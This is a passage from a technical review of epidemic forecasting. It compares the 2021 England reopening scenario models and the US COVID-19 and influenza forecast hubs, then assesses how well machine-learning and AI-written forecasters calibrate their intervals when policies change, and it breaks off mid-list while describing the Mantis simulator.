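In *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity*, the Warwick team (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2021) called behaviour after Step 4 "unquantifiable" and simulated many versions of it. The table shows five of them, under the team's default assumptions about vaccines.

| Return to normal mixing after 19 July | Peak admissions a day | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
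| Small change at first, normal after about seven months | 668 | 530–951 |
| Small change at first, normal by 11 October | 713 | 536–1,280 |
| Small change at first, normal by 9 August | 1,850 | 813–3,850 |
| Large change at first, normal by 30 August | 2,490 | 1,270–4,760 |
| Normal at once | 2,820 | 1,430–5,370 |

The intervals in the first and last rows do not overlap. Each interval covers uncertainty about the fitted parameters for one assumed path of behaviour, and the choice of path affected the projections more than most of that uncertainty did. The team also published the full range across all its paths, but explained that this range was not a 95% interval because the team could not assign probabilities to the paths. A government therefore could not learn from these results how likely 2,000 admissions a day were.

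Assumptions about vaccines mattered as much. With more cautious assumptions and an abrupt change in behaviour, the peak rose to 6,970 (3,660 to 12,600). Existing vaccine coverage was also uncertain, because nobody knew exactly how many people lived in England. By 1 July, the health service had given 1.98 million first doses to people aged 75 to 79, an age group with an official population of 1.94 million. If the true population was larger than the estimate, more people were unvaccinated than the official figures implied. Warwick found that 10% lower uptake would raise peak admissions to almost four times the default.

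In *Evaluating the Roadmap out of Lockdown for England*, Sonabend, Imai and colleagues (2021) at Imperial assumed that contacts would rise suddenly on 19 July, roughly doubling in the central scenario and increasing by 50% or 150% in the others. In the central scenario, the reproduction number that Delta would have during school terms if nobody were immune, which is (1 − p(t)) × R₀ in the notation of Thompson and colleagues, rises from 2.7 to 5.5. Projected peak admissions ranged from about a quarter of the previous winter's peak of 4,134 a day to six times that peak, or roughly 1,000 to 25,000 a day. The table shows totals from 2 July 2021 to 1 June 2022.

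| Imperial scenario | Admissions (95% interval) | Deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective vaccines, contacts up by half | 77,500 (38,700–155,100) | 9,400 (4,600–19,800) |
| Central vaccines, contacts doubled | 283,500 (161,800–445,400) | 36,700 (20,600–59,200) |
| Less effective vaccines, contacts up 2.5-fold | 820,700 (620,200–1,034,400) | 115,800 (81,700–143,600) |

Imperial also tested a gradual rise in contacts up to 1 September, which lowered the peak by more than 30%.

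LSHTM based its assumptions on mobile-phone data about people's movements. In *Updated roadmap assessment*, Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021) assumed that movement at workplaces would reach 80%, 85% or 90% of its level before the pandemic, and made similar assumptions for public transport. Under most scenarios, the projected wave peaked in August. LSHTM's *The projected effect of implementing roadmap Step 4 in England* projected 81,000 hospital admissions and 8,900 deaths between July and December if mobility was low, and 160,000 admissions and 18,000 deaths if it was high. Varying how far people gave up masks, distancing and testing changed the projections by about as much.

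SPI-M-O concluded that most scenarios peaked below January's level, but it could not rule out a wave as large or larger. It recommended contingency plans and warned that it would take several weeks after 19 July to know whether hospitals would come under severe pressure. The government went ahead and removed most of the rules, while its announcement, *Prime Minister confirms move to Step 4*, told the public to remain cautious.

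### A plateau instead of a peak

Admissions stayed on a high plateau for about four months instead of forming the single large wave that most scenarios showed, according to *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022), a review of Warwick's own work. Several of the slower scenarios projected peaks of about 670 to 950 admissions a day, close to the actual level. The observed path was therefore near or below the bottom of Imperial's range. The scenario with the slowest return to normal mixing was also the closest to the behaviour that Warwick later inferred.

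No scenario included the European football championship, which brought people together in June and July. Nor did any include the "pingdemic", the newspapers' name for what happened in late July, when the health service's phone app sent isolation alerts to a great many contacts of infected people and infections fell rapidly. Keeling and colleagues believe they could have foreseen that people would mix more during the championship, but not how much more.

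All three groups also assumed in their central scenarios that people would not respond to rising infections. Under that assumption, a wave grows until enough people are immune and then declines. If people become more careful when cases rise and relax when they fall, admissions can stay near one level for months. Waning vaccine protection would also prolong a wave, and Keeling and colleagues think that both contributed.

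Their review covers five sets of projections made before Step 4. The table summarises the errors they identified.

| Date in 2021 | Behaviour | Vaccines and variants | Result for admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Too little caution assumed | Protection too low, rollout too fast, no Delta | Within wide intervals |
| 29 March | Too little caution assumed | No Delta | Close until late July, with a small seasonal effect |
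| 4 May | Too little caution assumed | No Delta | Too low |
| 8 June | Too little caution assumed | Default protection against Delta too low | Too high |
| 6 July | Wide range, but no championship or pingdemic | Three levels of protection tested | Mostly within the combined range |

The March projection was accurate partly because two errors cancelled. The assumed return to normal mixing raised projected admissions, and the absence of Delta lowered them. In May, the effect of Delta outweighed the error about behaviour. In June, the errors about behaviour and vaccines both raised projected admissions, so the projections were too high. With the optimistic vaccine assumptions and Step 4 on 19 July, the June intervals contained the data until September, even though the assumed behaviour was still wrong.

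The errors about Delta and vaccines are the easiest to identify, because laboratory tests and studies of vaccinated people provided separate evidence. The column on behaviour is less certain. Warwick inferred caution by fitting the model to admissions, deaths and tests, so the estimate is also affected by any other errors the model makes about transmission. It includes masks and testing as well as contacts. The estimates for London closely followed phone data on travel and workplaces, but those for the North West followed it less closely. The contact survey supports the conclusion that people changed little after Step 3, but for the later months the effects of behaviour, waning immunity and the build-up of infections are hard to separate, and the review does not estimate how much each contributed to the plateau.

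The mistake about behaviour came from using evidence on imposing restrictions to predict the effect of lifting them. The Warwick team had assumed that people would respond to each step at once. The historical data seemed to support this, because people had quickly become more careful whenever a lockdown began. But they relaxed much more slowly when restrictions ended. For the early steps, the team had matched the planned rules with similar earlier ones, although Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2021) warned in March, in *Road Map Scenarios & Sensitivity*, that none of the steps was directly comparable to earlier controls.

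The compartmental models thus had the same gap in their data as Cognizant's network. But when data from Step 3 contradicted Warwick's guess about caution, the team could replace that one value and keep the rest of the model. Cognizant's team could retrain its network on new data, but the network contained no value for caution after a lockdown that the team could look up.

### Were the modellers too pessimistic?

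Journalists and other critics accused the modellers of consistently projecting far worse outcomes than occurred. Keeling and colleagues reply that their central projections were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and that admissions up to September 2021 generally fell within their 95% intervals. They say projected deaths were too high partly because treatment had improved. Early estimates of vaccine protection, which came from outside the team, were also slightly pessimistic.

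Keeling and colleagues also point out that the projections were meant to show what would happen under stated assumptions, and that they deliberately included cautious scenarios. The government wanted to know whether a step in the reopening could overwhelm hospitals, so modellers had to examine bad outcomes as well as likely ones. Runge and colleagues similarly list forecasting as only one of six purposes for which modellers design scenarios. Keeling and colleagues add that the modelling was among the few parts of the government's advice that the public could read, which made it easy for opponents of the policy to attack.

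The reply is convincing about admission numbers. The May projection was too low, which would not have happened if the team were consistently pessimistic. But the team reviewed its own projections and deliberately compared them with the data by eye rather than with a formal score, so the review gives no coverage figure. Some of the intervals were also so wide that containing the data is only weak evidence of accuracy.

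The critics have a stronger case about behaviour. All four sets of projections from February to June assumed less caution than the team later inferred, and an error that is always in the same direction is a bias. Delta hid this bias in the spring by pushing admissions up. The projections were conditional on their assumptions, but this cannot excuse the failures unless the successes are discounted too, because the March projection matched the data under assumptions that were wrong in two ways. The team corrected the bias in July, once it had data on what people had done after Step 3.

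## Real-time forecasts through new variants and disrupted influenza seasons

Unlike a scenario projection, a forecast for the next few weeks must allow for whatever policies, behaviour and variants occur. Modelling teams have published millions of these forecasts before the outcomes were known, and they are the largest body of evidence on how reliable prediction intervals are when conditions change. But they rarely isolate the effect of lifting restrictions. New variants, cold weather and changes in caution often coincided, and the evaluations cannot separate their contributions to a forecast's failure.

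### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect weekly forecasts in a common format. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The models included compartmental models, learned forecasters and mixtures of the two.

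Each week the hub combined the models' forecasts into an ensemble, for most of the period by taking medians. For example, the upper limit of the ensemble's 95% interval was the median of the models' upper limits. The hub also ran a simple baseline, which predicted that last week's number would repeat and based its interval on past week-to-week changes. Evaluators compare models by the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines the interval scores for several intervals with the error of the central prediction. A relative WIS of 0.8 means a score 20% better than the baseline's.

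Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models that forecast weekly deaths in the 50 states one to four weeks ahead, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The table shows a selection.

| Model of weekly deaths | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes, a compartmental model | 93% | 0.63 |
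| Hub ensemble | 90% | 0.61 |
| Baseline | 88% | 1.00 |
| GT-DeepCOVID, a neural network | 84% | 0.75 |
| MIT-DELPHI, a compartmental model | 82% | 0.99 |
| IHME's later SEIR model | 59% | 0.79 |
| UCLA-SuEIR, a compartmental model | 31% | 1.37 |

Compartmental models had both the best and the worst coverage in this selection. A model could also forecast accurately and still have poorly calibrated intervals. IHME's model, the successor to its spring 2020 death curve, scored 21% better than the baseline, but two in five outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals.

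The hub asked for forecasts that allowed for all possible changes in policy and behaviour, but most models made narrower assumptions. Only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that distancing would change during the forecast period.

### Deaths in four waves

The ensemble's 90% figure averages quiet and turbulent weeks, so Cramer and colleagues also examined individual states during four waves: the southern wave of summer 2020, the upper Midwest wave that autumn, the Alpha wave in Michigan in spring 2021 and the Delta wave of summer 2021. In all four, the models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

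Coverage differed greatly between the waves. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Michigan and Louisiana, they contained at least 95%, but only because they were "very wide", as the central predictions were biased there too. One of Florida and Louisiana represents the summer 2020 wave and the other represents the Delta wave, so the ensemble was overconfident in only one of those waves. The evaluation ended before Omicron.

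Over the whole evaluation, errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead, but most models had similar coverage at both horizons, so their intervals widened roughly in proportion to their errors. During the selected waves, however, coverage was lower four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

A few teams forecast further ahead, and their results bear more directly on reopening. Two of them forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, with an average WIS about three to four times as high as at one week. Wider intervals explain some of that increase, but the largest part came from outcomes above the predicted range, which suggests the models had not allowed enough for a new rise in deaths.

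### Cases, where nothing gives early warning

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because changes in reported cases precede changes in deaths by weeks. Cases have no comparable early signal, so a forecaster must predict a change in transmission from the first few weeks of its effects or, as after a reopening, before any effects appear.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. In November 2020, coverage across states fell below 50% even for the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts. The last ensemble forecasts that CDC published, in December 2021, had the worst weighted interval score (WIS) of the period. As Omicron spread, reported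 cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks. CDC then stopped publishing case forecasts because of the repeated failures.

Lopez and colleagues classified each week in each state by its estimated reproduction number. A week counted as increasing if the number had a 90% probability of being above one, and as decreasing if it had a 90% probability of being below one. Peaks and low points were the weeks between these phases. Nearly all models had their highest coverage at the low points. In the other phases, coverage was mostly below 95%, and it was generally worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Forecasts also lagged behind changes of direction, with forecasts of a clear rise most common for weeks that turned out to be the peak.

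The model with the best record, LNQ-ens1, was a learned forecaster that combined three machine-learning models, using weights its team set by hand each week. It was the only entry whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at national, state and county level. But its team stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record includes neither the Delta nor the Omicron wave. The hub collected only short descriptions of methods, and Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the model's success came from a particular component, a dataset or the weekly adjustment by hand.

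Cramer and colleagues warn that testing forecasts only at turning points, with the weeks chosen afterwards, favors models that regularly predict extreme changes. A model that forecast a doubling of cases every week would do very well in December 2021 and badly in almost all other weeks. Models therefore shouldn't be ranked by their performance in surges alone. The prediction intervals were still unreliable, because a 95% interval should include an occasional surge, and the surges reduced coverage far below what occasional misses would explain.

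### When the intervals widened

Coverage figures alone do not show whether intervals failed to widen or widened too little. For the baseline, part of the answer is that its interval width depends on past changes. If weekly cases in a state have never changed by more than 2,000, the baseline's interval for next week reaches about 2,000 above and below the latest count. If a variant then adds 10,000 cases in a week, the new count will fall outside that interval. The jump then becomes part of the record, so the interval stays wide through the following lull. Consistent with this, Lopez and colleagues report that the baseline did relatively badly at the low points between waves because its uncertainty was high then.

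The baseline's prediction intervals were therefore widest after the failure. The baseline always predicted no change, but it still beat most teams during rises and falls because its intervals were wider than theirs.

The evidence for the ensemble is less direct. In November 2020, its intervals missed most outcomes even one week ahead, when the rise was already visible in the data, so they had not widened enough before the wave or in its first weeks. The hub combined forecasts by taking medians, which hid disagreement between models, as it did in the scenario projections of spring 2021, and made a timely warning less likely. If three of nine models raise their upper limits sharply because a new variant has arrived, the median limit may barely move.

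In Michigan and Louisiana, the ensemble intervals for deaths were wide enough during a wave, but so wide that they were hard to plan with. The same method produced intervals that were too narrow in North Dakota and Florida.

### Influenza after a missing season

Influenza has a longer record than COVID-19 and usually peaks in winter, but the pandemic disrupted that pattern. School closures, distancing and masks reduced the spread of influenza as well as COVID-19, and the United States had almost no influenza in the winter of 2020–21. CDC's forecasting challenge, FluSight, has run every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

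Influenza returned at unusual times of year. In 2021–22, a second wave lasted from February into June. In 2022–23, hospital admissions rose steeply in October and November and peaked at 26,600 a week in early December. These seasons are a rough parallel to reopening, because people were returning to normal contacts after a long interruption. For these seasons, FluSight also switched its forecasting target from the share of doctor's visits for influenza-like illness to hospital admissions with confirmed influenza, which had very little historical data.

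*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome.

| Weeks ahead | 2021–22, whole season | 2021–22, worst week | 2022–23, whole season | 2022–23, worst week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 29% |
| 2 | 86% | – | 82% | – |
| 3 | 85% | – | 79% | – |
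| 4 | 83% | 62% | 78% | 15% |

The failures in 2022–23 were concentrated in certain weeks, which the season's averages don't show. In about two thirds of the weeks, at least 90% of outcomes fell inside the one-week-ahead prediction intervals. The worst result came in late November, during the steep rise, when seven in ten fell outside. Forecasts for different states also tend to miss in the same weeks, so 52 misses in one week are closer to one independent failure than to 52.

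Learned forecasters can lose good calibration from one season to the next. A random forest, SGroup-RandomForest, had coverage between 94% and 95% at all four horizons in 2021–22. In the next season, its coverage fell to 90% at one week and 80% at four weeks, although its accuracy relative to the baseline improved. Only one entry, LUcompUncertLab-humanjudgment, kept coverage above 80% from October 2022 to January 2023. Its name suggests that people rather than a fitted model supplied the forecasts. It did not meet the requirements for the full-season comparison.

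Mathis and colleagues suggest that the lack of comparable past data contributed to the poor intervals, and also mention changes in behaviour and reporting rules. They could not measure how much each factor contributed.

### Later seasons

The ensemble's intervals improved in later seasons. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) report that its 95% intervals for states and territories contained 81% of outcomes in 2022–23, 92% in 2023–24 and 91% in 2024–25. The teams had more data on hospital admissions in the later seasons. But the evaluation omits roughly the first six weeks of each forecasting period, which may include part of the rise. Another evaluation, described below, found that the ensemble's 90% intervals contained only 76% of outcomes in 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks.

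Frutos and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble could adapt to changing conditions by giving more weight to models that had recently done well. Each model's weight was proportional to exp(−θ × rWIS), where rWIS is its relative WIS over the past two, four or six weeks. A larger θ concentrates the weight on the best models. With θ = 5, a model with an rWIS of 0.8 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a model with an rWIS of 1.2. They capped each model's weight at 30% of the total.

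Weighting models by past performance helped in some seasons but not others. In the changeable 2024–25 season, a weighted mean based on only the previous two weeks of performance scored 20% better than the unweighted ensemble for national admissions, and its 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes. In 2022–23, the same method scored more than twice as badly as the unweighted ensemble. Using only recent results lets an ensemble adapt when conditions change, but two weeks of results are a poor guide to which model will do well next. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may remain the better choice until one alternative is consistently better.

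The contrast between accuracy and calibration was greatest for Influpaint, which Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) describe in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*. Influpaint is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that generates images from random noise. It treats an influenza season as an image, with weeks along one axis, states along the other and admissions as brightness, and fills in the missing weeks. In the real-time challenge of 2024–25, it ranked first of 36 models by average WIS, but its 90% intervals contained only 52.6% of outcomes and its 50% intervals only 14.8%.

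Training data were scarce even for influenza. Lemaitre and Lessler had 20 seasons of surveillance data and added 1,240 seasons simulated with epidemiological models. The best training mixture was 30% real and 70% simulated examples. Compared with that mixture, the WIS was 9% worse with real seasons alone and 12% worse with simulated seasons alone. Simulations can thus fill gaps in the record, but they depend on the assumptions built into them.

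### EpiFNP: comparing this season with earlier ones

Most of these forecasters have no explicit way to recognise an unfamiliar season. EpiFNP, which Harshavardhan Kamarthi and colleagues introduced in *When in Doubt* (2021), is an attempt to provide one. It is a neural network that bases its forecast on the resemblance between the current season and past ones, and it works roughly as follows:

- The network converts each past season, and the current season so far, into a position in a space of learned features. Similar curves should end up close together.
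- The program draws random links between the current season and past seasons. The closer two seasons are, the more likely a link is.
- The linked seasons, together with a summary of all past seasons, determine a distribution for the coming weeks.
- The program repeats the draws many times and combines the results into one forecast.

If the current season closely resembles several earlier ones that developed alike, most draws give similar forecasts and the interval is narrow. The interval should widen if the season resembles none, because the model then makes few links to past seasons and has little data to guide its forecast. The Gaussian processes in Cognizant's model and in Qian and colleagues' model use a similar idea. In tests on influenza data, EpiFNP was up to 2.5 times as accurate as earlier models and up to 2.4 times as well calibrated.

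It has the same weak point. The network learns what counts as similar from ordinary seasons, so if an abnormal season differs in a way that never mattered before, the network may place it next to a familiar one. In that case the links form as usual and the interval stays narrow.

Three researchers who developed EpiFNP later took part in FluSight, where the entry GT-FluFNP appears, from its name, to be a version of the model. Its 95% intervals contained 69% of outcomes in 2021–22 and 75% in 2022–23. The ensemble did better in both seasons. If GT-FluFNP also relied on comparison with past seasons, this was not enough to make its intervals reliable after the interruption.

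### EPI-SST and the season of 2019–20

In *EPI-SST*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. They compared their new model with EpiFNP and two other learned forecasters on the 2019–20 influenza season, which began normally and ended in the first COVID-19 lockdowns. Over 33 weeks from October 2019 to May 2020, the models forecast the percentage of doctor's visits that were for influenza-like illness, three weeks ahead.

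EPI-SST combines a neural network with the renewal equation, which calculates new infections from recent ones. Leaving out small corrections, the equation is:

i(h) = R(h) × [g₁ × i(h − 1) + … + g₆ × i(h − 6)]

Here i(h) is the level of infection h weeks ahead, and the fixed weights g₁ to g₆ reflect the delay between one infection and the next. The network supplies the multiplier R(h), which must stay between 0.1 and 4 and can roughly double or halve from one week to the next. This form prevents the forecast from drifting in ways no epidemic could. Chen and colleagues treat the multiplier as an internal quantity of the model and warn against drawing policy conclusions from it.

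A separate part of the network sets the width of the intervals. During training, a penalty pulls that width towards a reference level, which the team chose using data from outside the test season. Without the penalty, a network can reduce its training loss by widening the intervals around a few large errors.

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Qian and colleagues had also reported for their model. With y for the outcome, it is:

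CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most x, and the second term is 0 when x is below the outcome and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same unit as the forecast, here percentage points of doctor's visits. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0.23 if the outcome equals the mean, 0.60 if it is one standard deviation away and 1.45 if it is two. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

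The calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage for intervals at every level from 1% to 99%. An error of 0.037 means coverage was off by 3.7 percentage points on average.

EPI-SST achieved a CRPS of 0.750 and a calibration error of 0.037 in the training run featured in the paper. Results vary between runs because neural networks start from random parameters. The table gives averages over three runs.

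| Model | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| EPI-SST | 0.778 | 0.058 |
| EpiFNP | 0.884 | 0.254 |
| Recurrent neural process | 1.208 | 0.134 |
| Deep state-space model | 1.786 | 0.245 |

The prediction intervals of the three older models contained too few outcomes at most confidence levels. EpiFNP's central predictions were as accurate as EPI-SST's, with a root mean squared error of 1.45 compared with 1.46, so its higher CRPS came from its intervals. EpiFNP was designed to become less certain in unfamiliar seasons, but it was overconfident in this one.

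EPI-SST's success is harder to interpret because the test has only 33 outcomes. If the forecasts were independent, even perfect intervals would have an expected calibration error of about 0.055 by chance. The test therefore can't distinguish EPI-SST's three-run average of 0.058 from perfect calibration, and the difference between 0.037 and 0.058 means little. EpiFNP's error of 0.254 is much too large to be due to chance.

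Only about nine of the test's 33 weeks fall after mid-March 2020, when restrictions spread across the United States, so most of the score comes from an ordinary autumn and winter. EPI-SST could be well calibrated overall and still have poor coverage in those nine weeks. The data also changed in meaning, because COVID-19 has symptoms similar to those of influenza and the pandemic changed when people went to the doctor. EPI-SST's intervals may have been suitably wide all season without the model detecting the disruption, since the training penalty favours a steady width. On another dataset, weekly COVID-19 deaths, its calibration error rose from 0.055 at four weeks ahead to 0.164 at six, worse than EpiFNP's 0.138.

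Chen and colleagues ran the test more than six years after the season ended. They acknowledge the limitation of testing on a single season. Restrictions were being imposed during that season, and the test does not cover the lifting of restrictions after a peak.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

In 2025, AI systems began to write forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes ERA, in which a language model writes a program and repeatedly revises it to improve its score on a given task. A search procedure keeps the promising versions and develops them further.

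One task was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, the system tested its programs on the preceding weeks and used the best one to predict the following weeks. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, about 10% better than the official hub ensemble's 29, and were more accurate than the ensemble's in most of the 52 places. The improvement is notable because the ensemble had outperformed nearly all individual teams for years.

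The 2024–25 results provide little evidence about how forecasters perform when restrictions are lifted. The United States had no broad restrictions left to lift, and the circulating variants all descended from Omicron. Admissions rose and fell, but policy had been stable for more than a year. Choosing programs by their performance in the preceding weeks suits such a period. After a policy change, it would favour the programs that best fit the earlier conditions until enough new data had arrived. The weighted influenza ensembles had the same problem. The average WIS also does not indicate coverage, as Influpaint's first place in 2024–25 showed.

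The comparison was also retrospective, whereas the hub's teams had to submit forecasts before the outcomes were known. As in Qian and colleagues' comparison, figures that health authorities corrected later can give a retrospective forecast an unfair advantage. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examines this problem. Influpaint, for example, did much better in a retrospective test than in real use. When Lemaitre and Lessler ran its final version on corrected data for 2024–25, its 90% intervals contained 85% of outcomes, compared with 52.6% for the forecasts they had submitted during the season. The model had improved in the meantime, so corrected data account for only part of the gap.

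## Models designed to predict under unfamiliar policies

The forecasters in the hubs learn from past outbreaks, which offer little guidance when a government does something new. Researchers have tried to address this by building rules about human behaviour into a model, training it on simulated epidemics, giving it policies as text, or starting from a network already trained on many other time series. The table shows an example of each.

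| Substitute for the missing data | Example | Policy input | What the main tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about behaviour | SL-BiLEM | A strictness score from 0 to 1 | Size of errors |
| Simulated epidemics | Mantis | None | Errors and coverage |
| Text about policies | PandemicLLM | Text | Predicted trend in hospitalisations |
| Other time series | Chronos-2, TimesFM | None in the tests described below | Size of errors |

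### Rules about behaviour: SL-BiLEM

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, start from an SEIR model and split its contact rate into four factors:

β(t) = β₀ × m_policy(t) × m_media(t) × m_comp(t)

Here β₀ is the transmission rate without restrictions or caution. Each other term has the form m = 1 − ρ × x, where x is the strength of the policy, the media coverage or the public's compliance, from 0 to 1, and ρ is the largest reduction the factor can achieve. By default, ρ is 0.5 for policy and 0.4 for compliance, so a lockdown with a strength of 0.9 multiplies transmission by 0.55, and full compliance multiplies it by a further 0.6. With the default β₀ and recovery rate, the two together lower the reproduction number from 3 to 0.99.

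"Compliance" here means how cautiously people behave. A small neural network calculates it from the strictness of the policy and a risk signal, which is the number of cases in the past seven days as a share of the population. The signal reaches its maximum when 1% of the population has tested positive within a week. Nobody observes compliance directly, so the network has to learn it from its effect on case counts, under three rules:

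- Compliance never falls when risk rises. The network's weights cannot be negative, the same device that kept Cognizant's network from predicting faster growth under stricter rules.
- Compliance changes smoothly. Training adds a penalty proportional to the squared daily changes in m_comp.
- Compliance never jumps far. By default, m_comp can change by at most 0.1 a day.

Wang and colleagues argue that a new policy may break the statistical patterns in past data, but people will still become more careful as danger grows and change their habits gradually. Rules based on these two assumptions exclude models that fit the past equally well but imply implausible behaviour. The rules also improved ordinary forecasts. On data from an Illinois school district, removing them raised the error by 33%, compared with 22% for removing the policy term and 18% for removing the learned compliance.

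### A lockdown on day 21

To test the model under an unfamiliar policy, the team trained it on days 1 to 20 of an outbreak, when strictness never exceeded 0.3 (little more than official advice). The model then forecast days 21 to 35, when a sudden lockdown raised strictness to 0.9. The table gives the root mean squared error in cases.

| Model | Familiar conditions | After the lockdown | Increase |
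|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 7.32 | 90.9 | 1,142% |
| Prophet, which extends trends and seasonal patterns | 10.76 | 59.2 | 450% |
| EARTH, a neural network with epidemiological structure | 8.85 | 34.2 | 287% |
| SEIR with a policy step | 9.95 | 21.9 | 120% |
| SL-BiLEM | 7.12 | 10.9 | 53% |

SL-BiLEM was the most accurate of the five models in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. This test therefore does not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy in familiar conditions is a poor guide to usefulness, though the conclusion may still be right. They state that the convolutional network was the most accurate model in familiar conditions, but SL-BiLEM's error there is lower in their own figures. The paper's main comparison gives an even lower error, 6.93, for an SEIR model in which people react once cases pass a threshold. SL-BiLEM also beat the convolutional network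 on the paper's two other datasets, from a cruise ship and a boarding school.

The percentages are also doubtful. The errors for familiar conditions are identical to those for the Illinois school district in the main comparison. That district recorded 383 cases over 47 observations, or about eight per observation, so an error of 90.9 would be eleven times the average count. The team assigned the district's policies strictness levels of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, not 0.9. The lockdown test therefore probably used a different outbreak with more cases, perhaps a simulated one. If so, the increases reflect both the lockdown and the change of data. If the team simulated the outbreak with equations like those of SL-BiLEM, the test also favoured their model.

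Comparing the errors after the lockdown avoids the first of these problems, since all five models forecast the same days. SL-BiLEM's error was half that of the SEIR model with a policy step and about an eighth of the convolutional network's. But the models had different inputs. SL-BiLEM received the strictness score, and the SEIR model received the date of the intervention. EARTH cannot use policy data, and the paper describes the purely data-driven models as having no explicit representation of interventions. A model given no information about a lockdown will naturally continue the old trend. The test would have revealed more about learned forecasters if it had included a convolutional network with strictness as an input, as in Cognizant's model.

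SL-BiLEM's advantage over the SEIR model is more informative, but it depends on the assumed value of ρ, the maximum reduction. The team set ρ to 0.5 and assumed a linear effect, so the policy term falls from 0.85 at a strictness of 0.3, the highest in the training data, to 0.55 at the lockdown's strictness of 0.9. The training algorithm does not list ρ among the parameters it estimates. The lowest value in the team's tuning range would give a policy term of 0.82 under lockdown, and the highest would give 0.28. The good result therefore shows that the assumed effect suited this lockdown, but not that the model learned the effect from milder measures.

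The test also covers only 15 days and one policy change, which imposed restrictions instead of lifting them. Errors therefore had less chance to compound than they would after a reopening.

The team tested the model's intervals separately, on simulated epidemics in which they knew the true effect of changing the policy. All 27 of the 95% intervals contained the true effect, and their average width was 23% of the effect. Perfectly calibrated intervals would all contain it in only about a quarter of such tests, so the result is encouraging but cannot establish coverage precisely. The task was also easier than forecasting, because the model had already been fitted to the whole epidemic before it estimated how another policy would have changed it.

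Changing β₀ by 20% altered the sizes of the estimated effects by up to 114%, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same in 95% of these runs. A government could therefore trust the model's ranking of two reopening plans more than its predicted number of cases under either, provided that the model represents behaviour roughly correctly.

### How SL-BiLEM would treat a reopening

The rules about behaviour fix the direction of the public's response but barely limit its speed. With the default settings, m_comp ranges from 0.6 at full compliance to 1 at none, so a limit of 0.1 a day lets people abandon all caution in four days. The default smoothness penalty for such a change is only 0.0004, which is negligible beside the other terms in the training loss. By contrast, the Warwick team found that people in England relaxed over months in 2021.

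In SL-BiLEM, compliance depends only on the strictness score and the number of cases, so the model can represent slow relaxation only if one of these changes slowly. Like Cognizant's network, it therefore treats a town with few cases and no restrictions the same way whether or not the town has just been through a lockdown. SL-BiLEM's risk signal covers only one week, while Cognizant's network had a memory of three weeks.

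The non-negative weights also mean that, for a given level of risk, compliance cannot rise when restrictions end. The model therefore cannot represent people who take more care because the government has stopped protecting them. Wang and colleagues cite research on "pandemic fatigue", in which caution declines although the danger has not, but their model cannot reproduce it because compliance is a fixed function of current risk and strictness.

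SL-BiLEM has one advantage over the central scenarios for England's reopening, which assumed that people would not respond to rising infections. In SL-BiLEM, people become more cautious as cases rise, so the model can produce a plateau like the one that followed the reopening.

An experiment on the Illinois data suggests how quickly a learned model of behaviour goes out of date. The team learned the compliance function in one period and used it in another. Compared with a function fitted to the target period, the error was 20% higher when the two periods were close together and 58% higher when they were further apart. Ignoring compliance raised the error by 132%, so an outdated function was better than none. The series ran only from 25 March to 15 June 2022, so a function learned during a lockdown may lose at least as much accuracy by the time the lockdown ends.

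### Simulated reopenings: Mantis

Simulators can generate as many examples of restrictions being lifted as needed, so they can supply training data that historical records lack. *Mantis* (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025) is a neural network with about 150 million parameters, trained entirely on simulated outbreaks. The training data covered more than 400 million days and included diseases that spread directly between people, through insects and through contaminated water. It uses up to 112 weeks of reported cases, hospital admissions or deaths to predict a distribution for each week, up to eight weeks ahead.

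Each simulated outbreak of a respiratory disease lasts 2,000 days, and a quarter of these outbreaks allow restrictions. If the other simulations are of similar length, the training data contain about 200,000 outbreaks, about 50,000 of them with a policy that can switch on and off. No historical record contains nearly as many.

The simulator follows a simple procedure for restrictions on contact:

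- Restrictions begin, after a delay of up to three weeks, when daily cases pass a threshold between 1 and 100 per 100,000 people.
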